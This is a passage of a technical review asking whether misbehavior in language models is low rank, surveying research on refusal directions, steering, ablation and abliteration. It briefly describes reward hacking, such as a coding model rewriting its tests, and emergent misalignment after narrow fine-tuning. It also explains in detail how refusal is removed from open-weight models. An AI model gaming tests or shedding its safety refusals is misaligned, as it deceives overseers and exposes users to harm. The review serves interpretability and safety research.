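# Is misbehavior low rank in weight and activation space?

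## What it means for a behavior to be low rank, and what would show it

Researchers call a language model's behavior low rank when a few directions account for it, either in the model's internal states or in the change that training made to its weights. The term comes from linear algebra, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts along. The idea interests AI safety researchers because nobody can inspect a modern model's billions of parameters one by one, but if a few directions account for an unwanted behavior, someone could find and remove them.

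Three behaviors come up most often in this research. Refusal is a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests, and the misbehavior is the loss of that habit. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after further training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models on subtly wrong answers in a single field, such as medicine, and the models then answered open-ended questions with extreme sexism and talk of AI superiority. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this misbehavior is uneven across test questions. Reward hacking is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests its program has to pass.

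### Activations, weights and updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, whose length stays the same from the first layer to the last: 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Soligo and colleagues used. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both read the stream and add their output back to it:

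x̃ = x + Attention(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Activation space is the vector space that contains these states. A direction in it is a vector r of length 1, and the dot product h·r measures how far a state h extends along r.

The layers compute with weight matrices. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, turns each matrix W into W + ΔW, and ΔW is the weight update. Full fine-tuning puts no limit on ΔW. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, does. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained only two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

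W′ = W + BA

If W is d_out × d_in, then B is d_out × k and A is k × d_in, so the product BA has rank at most k. The method trains k(d_in + d_out) numbers instead of d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

To look inside a finished update, researchers use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size:

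ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along u. The squared singular values add up to the squared size of the whole matrix, and a piece's energy is its share of this sum. Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Stable rank is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square, so small pieces add little to it.

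An update with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 3. The squares are 9, 1 and 1, which sum to 11, so the stable rank is 11/9, or about 1.2, and the largest singular value accounts for 9/11 of the energy, or about 82%. Someone could therefore describe the update as using three directions, based on its exact rank, or little more than one, based on its stable rank.

On real updates the two measures can disagree far more than that, because even slight noise makes a matrix full rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares an update from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with pure noise (the difference between two random initializations of the same model). Counting the singular values above 1% of the largest gives 97% of full rank for the update and 99.6% for the noise, so by this measure fine-tuning looks almost random. Stable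 rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower for the update than for the noise. A claim that an update is low rank therefore needs to specify the measure and the baseline.

### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The usual way to find a direction for a behavior is the difference in means. Run the model on examples of the behavior and on contrasting examples, record the residual stream at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

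d = mean(h on examples) − mean(h on contrasts), r = d / ‖d‖

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues needed only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate refusal directions at every layer and at several token positions. They then picked the best candidate using separate validation prompts.

Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

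h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The same α can be a strong push in one layer and a weak one in another, because the typical length of the residual stream changes with depth. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports strength as a fraction of that length.

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along r and leaves the rest alone:

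h′ = h − (h·r)r

In two dimensions, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then h·r = 2, and the new state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with r is zero. Every state that differs from h only along r maps to this same point, so the later layers receive the same input for all of them.

Ablation looks like an intervention on a running model, but a permanent edit of the weights has the same effect. Arditi and colleagues give the argument. Suppose a matrix W adds its output Wt to a stream that stands at x. Ablating the sum gives

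x + Wt − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t

If every earlier contribution has already had its component along r removed, then rᵀx is zero and the first bracket is x. This leaves an ordinary layer with W replaced by W − r(rᵀW). The subtracted term has rank 1 because it is a column, r, times a row, rᵀW. The two operations match only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream: the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, the output matrices of attention and MLP in every layer, and any output biases. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs per layer, each expert needs its own edit. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) edited each expert this way in GPT-OSS-20B.

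This is the cleanest link between activation space and weight space, but it is narrow. One direction in activation space corresponds to a rank-1 edit of each matrix that writes to the residual stream, with the same r in every edit. A rank-1 update learned in training has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v can differ from matrix to matrix. Such an update also writes along u in proportion to the input's component along v, whereas steering adds the same vector for every input. Evidence about a direction in activation space therefore doesn't carry over to a trained rank-1 update, or the reverse, without a further experiment.

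### Five claims under one name

"The misbehavior is low rank" can mean any of the following.

- (a) Adding one direction to the activations causes the behavior.
- (b) Removing that direction stops the behavior.
- (c) A low-rank weight update can install the behavior.
- (d) A weight update that was free to take any rank turns out to have low rank.
- (e) The direction or subspace carries the misbehavior and little else.

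None of these follows from another. If a model has several routes to the same behavior, pushing along one would produce the behavior, but blocking that one would leave the others open, so (a) would hold and (b) would fail. The reverse can also happen, because removing a direction may stop a behavior by destroying something the behavior depends on, such as the model's ability to recognize a harmful request or to write a sentence. Experiments on refusal have tested both addition and removal, but Arditi and colleagues still acknowledge that their refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

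Claim (c) is about what is possible. Rank-1 adapters that make a model broadly misaligned exist, but training at rank 1 produces a rank-1 update whatever the behavior is. Only training without the constraint can show whether the low rank comes from the behavior or the method. There is reason to expect a difference, because *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) documents that LoRA leaves "intruder dimensions" in the finished weight matrices, which are new leading singular vectors unlike any in the original model, and that full fine-tuning leaves none. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the phenomenon as widely replicated. The behavior itself may also change with the method, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the breadth of emergent misalignment depends on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning produced it.

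Ordinary training provides a counterexample to (d) as a general law. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), full training of Llama-2-7B on code produced updates that needed 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to capture 90% of their variance. The rank was already this high at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training. But this was a long run on a large body of code, and a short fine-tune on a few thousand bad answers might well behave differently.

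A subtractive defense, one that removes a direction, subspace or adapter thought to carry a misbehavior, needs (b) and (e), because removal has to stop the behavior and leave the rest of the model usable. Claim (a) is useful supporting evidence, but the defense doesn't require it. Claim (d) would make the search easier, since there would be fewer pieces to check. Claim (c) doesn't directly help the defender and, if anything, counts against the defense, because a behavior that a tiny update can install is also easy to put back. Results for (a) and (c) are the easiest to get, which may be why people who are enthusiastic about subtraction tend to rely on them.

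### Why the largest piece may be the wrong one

Suppose the earlier update with singular values 3, 1 and 1 came from fine-tuning on bad medical advice written in a brisk, confident tone. The first piece responds to any question (v₁) and writes "brisk tone" (u₁). The second responds to medical questions (v₂) and writes "harmful advice" (u₂). The third affects formatting. For a medical question with input v₁ + v₂, the update adds 3u₁ + u₂ to the residual stream.

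Rank truncation that keeps only the largest piece preserves 82% of the energy but removes the harmful behavior, leaving a model that is brisk and safe. Deleting the largest piece instead, because it seems most likely to cause the harm, leaves a polite model that still gives dangerous advice. The harmful piece holds only 1/11 of the energy, about 9%. How much each piece writes also depends on the inputs. If medical questions produce a component of 10 along v₂, the second piece writes 10u₂, more than three times what the first writes. Singular values rank the pieces as though inputs were spread evenly over all directions, but in real models they are unevenly spread.

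A similar gap between energy and effect appears in real updates. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the weight change that turns a base model into an aligned chat model and extracted its leading singular directions, which some proposed defenses treat as a "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned model on math problems in one run and on harmful answers in another, and projected each update onto the subspace. Each projection kept the same amount of energy as a projection onto a random subspace of equal size. But for equal energy, the leading directions preserved more of both the math skill and the harmfulness than random directions did.

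That result bears most directly on (e). The math run showed that almost any update in these directions changes the model a lot. A test that measured only harmful behavior would have wrongly suggested that safety is located in them.

### Good behavior is low-dimensional too

A rank-1 LoRA can change a model along many dimensions, because rank is a property of a single matrix and a model has many. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B modifies 196 matrices and trains about 2.5 million parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 560 such matrices, seven in each of its 80 layers. The LoRA gives each matrix its own direction to read from and its own direction to write to, and the layers combine the results nonlinearly.

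A different measure does count for the whole model at once. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of free parameters with which training can still solve it to a given standard. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it for the models of that period. They held the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed, drew a random projection P, and trained only a short vector z:

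θ = θ₀ + Pz

Aghajanyan and colleagues then looked for the shortest z that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to learn to tell whether two sentences paraphrase each other and 774 to learn to tell whether two questions ask the same thing. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. The number needed fell as pretraining went on and was generally lower for larger models. They suggest this is because pretraining compresses tasks, meaning that most of what a task requires is already in the model and fine-tuning only has to select it.

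This work inspired Hu and colleagues to develop LoRA, and low intrinsic dimension is easy to confuse with low rank, but an update can have one without the other. A rank-1 LoRA has the lowest possible rank and millions of free parameters. A random projection from 207 numbers has few free parameters, but the update it gives each large matrix almost certainly has full rank, because it is a mixture of random matrices. The LoRA paper hypothesized that updates have a low "intrinsic rank", which does not follow from low intrinsic dimension.

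Recent figures are more extreme. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, shared across all its matrices. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised the model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%, and it generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives further evidence that a few directions account for most of the gains from fine-tuning, and *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension.

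The ability to solve math problems can fit in a 26-byte adapter, so finding that a misbehavior also fits in a small adapter doesn't, on its own, show that misbehavior is special. A more informative test compares the rank of a bad fine-tune with that of a good one that matches it in everything else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, includes suitable pairs. For twelve of its thirteen harmful datasets, it has a control fine-tune on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, the same settings and the same random seed. The benchmark uses these pairs to compare behavior, but they could also be used to compare rank. The training method has to match as well. Comparing a reward hacker trained by reinforcement learning with a misaligned model trained by supervised fine-tuning would partly measure the gap that Morris and colleagues found between the two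 methods on harmless math.

### Controls

The most common control is a matched-norm random direction, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length. It tests whether any change of that size would have altered the behavior. This control is easy to outperform because in 5,120 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only 1/√5,120, or 0.014. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the same spread when testing a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. None of its 320 random directions matched the tested direction's effect, though one in twenty produced more than half of it.

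They then tried harder controls. Random directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most came closer to the original direction's performance, but again none matched it. Next they rebuilt the direction from the same pairs of examples after randomly flipping the sign of each pair, which is meant to scramble the label. Four of 320 such directions beat the original, but all four had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they kept much of the label information that the flipping was supposed to remove. The case for the direction is therefore weaker than the first comparison suggests, but the last comparison does not refute it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosine between each control and the tested direction, which lets readers see whether a control that performs well is nearly the same direction.

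One random direction is too few for a control. In the steering experiments of *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. A subspace needs controls that match both its rank and how much of the model's activity it carries. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a random subspace of the same rank left the misalignment rate practically unchanged, at 27.5%. But the paper also acknowledges that a random subspace may carry much less of the model's activity than the tested one, and that the study did not include a control matched for this.

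Comparing a misbehavior direction with unrelated meaningful directions is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones, because meaningful directions also lie in the part of the space the model uses. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless material, such as examples of a data format, can weaken refusal. If a formatting vector and a "misalignment" vector have similar effects on safety, the "misalignment" label is doubtful.

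Whitening rescales activation space so that every direction varies equally. Suppose that over ordinary text one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.5, and that misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by (2, 1) on average. The raw difference in means points mainly along the first coordinate. Measured in standard deviations, the difference is (0.2, 2), so the second coordinate accounts for nearly all of the separation. Whitening also keeps two directions from looking alike merely because both have large components along the same noisy coordinates. A related problem affects interventions, because vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore tuned each direction until all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts equally, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability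 distributions differ.

Coherence checks matter because a broken model also gives no misaligned answers. Ablation can break a model because a state with one component set to zero may not be one the model can use. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports one model that produced nonsense after ablation. Subtler damage is harder to find. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit, then retested them on fresh questions. In the retest, 37.5% of the settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point still changed the behavior and met the limit, compared with 72.7% under a limit of three points. Some settings that passed had damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

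Finally, a finding about fine-tuning needs several seeds, meaning repeated training runs that differ only in their random choices. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trains each model once per dataset. Using the same seed for both models in a pair makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much both results would change with another seed. For claims about rank, repeated runs also show whether training finds the same direction each time or a different one that works equally well. A direction taken from one model can help remove misbehavior from another only if training finds that direction consistently.

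## Testing for a single direction: refusal

Researchers have tested refusal for a single direction more thoroughly than any other behavior. The claim is that one direction in a chat model's residual stream controls whether the model declines a harmful request. If so, adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests (claim (a) above), and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones (claim (b)). Unlike in reward hacking or emergent misalignment, the direction here produces the desired behavior.

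### The original result

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). They chose the candidate direction that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. Removing the chosen direction at every layer made them refuse less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse ordinary requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues had chosen this direction from the candidates by measuring these same two effects, so the experiment shows that a working direction exists, but not that it is the only one. They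 call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction.

An attack that changes only the prompt, not the model, also seems to work through the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix lowered the state's component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This evidence comes from only one model and one suffix.

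The intervention had little effect on other abilities. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (tests of general knowledge, science questions and grade-school math) changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what a chat model might refuse, so the drop may reflect the change in refusal rather than damage to a separate ability.

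One result from Arditi and colleagues fits the single-direction account less well. With the developer's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests on a standard benchmark, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. For the 70B version, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though Arditi and colleagues doubt that its content explains the whole gap. The edit evidently left the Llama models some way to refuse.

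### Cones of refusal directions

Averages over prompts give one direction per layer and position, so a study that relies on them is unlikely to find others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by gradient descent. They defined a refusal direction as one where adding more of it steadily raises the probability of refusal, and removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones.

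The single directions this search found removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, and they did less damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the direction from the search lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

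Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They searched for N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N of length 1 such that any mixture of them with no negative weights is a refusal direction:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Such a region is a cone. Negative weights are not allowed because moving backward along one of the vectors weakens refusal and would cancel what the others add. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and removed each in turn. As the dimension grew, the weakest of these directions became less effective, and this decline began at lower dimensions in smaller models.

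Removing any single direction in a five-dimensional cone is supposed to be enough to stop refusal, so the cone's dimension is not the number of directions someone has to remove.

A toy model shows how this can happen even when the decision depends on one number. Suppose a harmful request produces a state with a component of 3 along b₁ and 3 along b₂, a harmless request produces zero along both, and the model refuses whenever the sum of the two components exceeds 4. The harmful request scores 6, and removing either b₁ or b₂ lowers the score to 3, so the model complies. Adding either 5b₁ or 5b₂ to a harmless state raises its score to 5, so the model refuses. Every mixture of b₁ and b₂ with nonnegative weights also passes both tests. The direction (b₁ − b₂)/√2 fails them because moving along it raises one component and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. The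 refusal directions therefore form a two-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends only on the component along b₁ + b₂.

If N perpendicular vectors contribute equally to the score, removing one takes away 1/N of it. With five vectors, that is only 20%, which may not bring the score below the threshold. The toy model therefore also reproduces the decline that Wollschläger and colleagues saw as the dimension of their cones increased.

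### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Removing a direction v from the state h leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at the point of the edit, but it can change that component in later layers. The next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole state, so what it adds along r may depend on the component along v. Suppose a layer adds max(0, v·h) along r. If v·h is 2, the layer adds 2r. With v removed, v·h is 0 and the layer adds nothing, so later layers receive a smaller component along r.

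In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues took the difference-in-means direction and a perpendicular refusal direction found by search. They removed each in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two were not causally independent even though they were perpendicular.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine between the state and the other unchanged at every layer they checked. With this condition added to the search, they still found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Removing any of them worked better than removing a random vector, though the directions found later worked less well. Removing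 several together worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference in means.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They may be right, but improvement from removing more directions doesn't establish this. In the toy model, removing b₁ and b₂ together brings the score to 0 instead of 3, even though there is only one decision. They also trained every direction to reproduce harmful answers from a model with the difference-in-means direction removed, and they acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

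### Different kinds of refusal, one control

Chat models also decline harmless requests, for example when they lack the information or ability to comply, or when a user treats them as human by asking about their childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, unsupported tasks, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

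The directions differed across categories. In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for refusals over missing information or ability. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Adding more of it raised the model's refusal rates together, both for requests it should refuse and for requests it should answer. The choice of direction changed the wording instead. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

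Most of the rates that Joad and colleagues tabulate come from pushes so strong that the model refuses nearly everything, and any direction that can cause this would look the same. In the more informative comparison across weaker pushes, the directions for missing information and ability took effect a little more gradually but followed the same trade-off.

To see why the directions act alike, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a core of features that many categories share and a long tail specific to one or a few. Adding a direction built from ten refusal features gave the same trade-off, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

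Some arithmetic makes the connection between a shared core and a single control clearer. Let c be a shared direction, let each category i have its own direction sᵢ, and let all of these be perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose the category's refusal direction is an equal mix:

dᵢ = (c + sᵢ)/√2

Any two of these directions have a cosine of exactly 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues typically measured. Adding any of them pushes the state along c by the same amount, so if c controls refusal, all 11 have the same effect on it. However, removing a single dᵢ from a state that points along c leaves half of the component along c. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the category-specific parts relative to the shared part, so removing the average takes out 11/12 of the component, or about 92%.

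Joad and colleagues removed directions from each model's activations and counted how many previously refused harmful prompts the model no longer refused. In Gemma, removing the direction from any single category stopped at most 14.1% of these refusals, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories stopped 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% in Llama, and 73.5% and 87.1% in Qwen. So a weak result from removing one direction may only mean that the direction came from too narrow a set of prompts. Joad and colleagues also state that removing the general safety direction alone makes safety refusals collapse, but on the pooled prompts this stopped only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals.

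In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off, both when adding the behavior and when removing it. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Different extraction methods gave different directions with comparable effects, as expected if refusal directions form a cone.

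The result was different for instructed refusal, in which the system prompt tells the model to decline everything, even a harmless question about nuclear fusion. Removing the direction for harmful requests barely reduced these refusals. Removing subspaces of up to five dimensions, extracted from examples of refusing and compliant answers, had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced the refusals but also damaged the text.

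This doesn't show that instructed refusal needs six or more dimensions. Wang and colleagues extracted the safety directions from states at the end of a prompt, and the instructed-refusal subspaces from states at the end of a finished answer. A state after a written refusal may not contain what led to the refusal. But intervening on the safety direction did not stop instructed refusals, which suggests that the direction represents something like "this request is harmful" more than "decline this request", a possibility Arditi and colleagues raised themselves. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions, and some successful attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

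The number of dimensions also depends on what is measured. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more principal components to capture 80% of the variance in activations on harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses than on harmful requests that it refuses. This count measures how varied the activations are, not how many directions someone has to change to stop the refusals. It may be higher simply because the harmless requests cover more subjects.

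### When removing one direction is not enough

The cone and the shared core both explain why changing one direction is enough to change refusal even though many directions can represent it. But there are several reports of models in which removing one well-chosen direction fails, which neither the cone nor the shared core explains.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) trained a self-organizing map of 16 points on the activations of harmful prompts. A self-organizing map is a grid of points that training pulls toward the data while keeping neighbors on the grid close together, so the grid spreads over the region the data occupy. They subtracted the average harmless activation from each point to get 16 directions. A map with a single point converges to the average harmful activation, so the difference in means is a special case of this method. They then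 searched for the sets of two to seven directions whose removal best suppressed refusal.

The figures below, from Piras and colleagues, are the percentages of harmful test requests that each edited model complied with. The gradient column uses one direction found with the method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

| Model | Difference in means | One gradient direction | Two map directions | Best set of two to seven |
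|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 1 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 32 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen-7B | 81 | 83 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen-14B | 75 | 46 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 76 | 89 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B with an added defense | 5 | 1 | 16 | 26 |

The best results came from five to seven directions, but the extra directions mattered more in some models than in others. For Gemma, a better single direction worked nearly as well as several, so the difference in means had been a poor estimate of that direction. For three of the Qwen models, one direction already accounted for most of the effect. Llama-3-8B is the strongest case for more than one direction, because compliance was 32% with the better single direction and 82% with two. Even that comparison is uneven, because Piras and colleagues used a judge model to pick the best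 of many combinations of map directions but did not run the same search over single directions.

Llama-2-7B is a weaker case because its results depend on the system prompt. Piras and colleagues tested every model with its default prompt and could not reproduce the 22.6% attack success rate that Arditi and colleagues had reported with the prompt. Without the prompt, Arditi and colleagues reached 79.9% with one direction, more than Piras and colleagues reached with seven directions and the prompt. The additional directions may be counteracting a second source of refusal, the safety guidelines written in the prompt, rather than additional dimensions of the first.

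Several of the map directions are also moderately or strongly aligned with each other and with the difference in means, so the seven cover fewer than seven clearly separate dimensions. When all seven were removed from Llama-2-7B, the average distance of harmful prompts' activations from their center fell from 5.85 to 1.25, so much of what distinguished one harmful prompt from another was also lost. This counts against claim (e), which requires the subspace to carry little besides the behavior.

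Larger reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, gave stronger evidence against a single direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a nonlinear classifier f to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, and then computed the average of its gradients multiplied by their own transposes:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

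The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. Finding them takes seconds on a laptop, while the cone search takes hours. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models answered a smaller share of harmful requests after these directions were removed. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 52% with one direction removed and 92% with five removed. The shares were 20% and 73% at 8 billion parameters, and 6% and 19% at 14 billion. Removing the difference in means did no better at the two larger sizes, where the models answered 7% and 6%.

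Removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in the 8B and 14B models, so the gains from removing the extra directions there are not just the result of general damage. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised compliance from 22% to 45%. When Winninger added the directions in the 8B model instead, the first induced refusal, the second did so on some prompts before the text became nonsense, and the remaining three had no clear effect. Because the later directions help with removal but fail the addition test, it is unclear whether they represent refusal itself or something that refusal depends on. In the 14B model, removing five directions reduced refusal so little that the experiment cannot show how many would be enough, or whether any linear subspace would be.

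*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three single directions on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, and these also largely failed to turn refusals into coherent answers. The direction from the end of the prompt did so for 4% of refusals, and the one from the last token of the chain of thought for none. The third, averaged over the whole chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent. Without a coherence check, it would have looked like the best of the three.

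A plausible reason for the difference is that a reasoning model can consider a request over many tokens, which gives it repeated chances to refuse. None of these experiments tested that explanation, and the smaller reasoning models in Winninger's study were easy to edit.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

If safety training has been spreading refusal over more dimensions, removing a direction should work less well on recent models. The developer of a competing method says it does work less well. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) tested this on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models. Abliteration is the common name for editing a model's weights to remove refusal. Young applied the same methods to both models in each pair, under the same limits, and had an automatic judge count how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused.

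The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three or four methods that remove between one and four directions. The last column is for the competing method, which fits an edit of rank 50 or less to each matrix without estimating a refusal direction.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After rank-50 edits |
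|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits the developer's account. Its two models refused about equally often before editing. Direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer one, but the rank-50 edits worked on both. The OLMo increase is also the only one that exceeded run-to-run variation under both of Young's estimates of that variation. Repeating the runs for the small Qwen pair with a second random seed changed refusal rates by up to 25 points. The Gemma increase came entirely from one collection of requests for malicious code, and on the four public prompt sets the newer Gemma was slightly easier to edit.

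Young did not measure the rank of refusal in any of these models, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that refusal has more dimensions in OLMo. Young cites one possible mechanism, a finding in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that more varied opening phrases for refusals raise the rank of the associated activation changes and make removing a single vector less effective. Architecture is another possible cause. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction removed from the weights. Correcting one of the methods for this lowered the remaining refusal by 3 to 20 points, and the drop was larger in the newer model of each pair.

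In Young's study, two methods that each remove a single direction from Qwen3.8-27B left 74% and 14% of the prompts refused, and a method that removes four directions left 38%. How a method estimates and removes the direction mattered more on this model than how many directions it removed. On Olmo-3.1-32B, the four-direction method left 42% refused, fewer than the 65% and 68% left by the single-direction methods. These rates also depend on the limits Young set. On the same Olmo model, someone else's published edit left 0.7% refused, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit. A refusal rate after editing is thus weak evidence about dimensionality unless someone also shows that no better edit of the same rank exists.

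### From refusal to misbehavior

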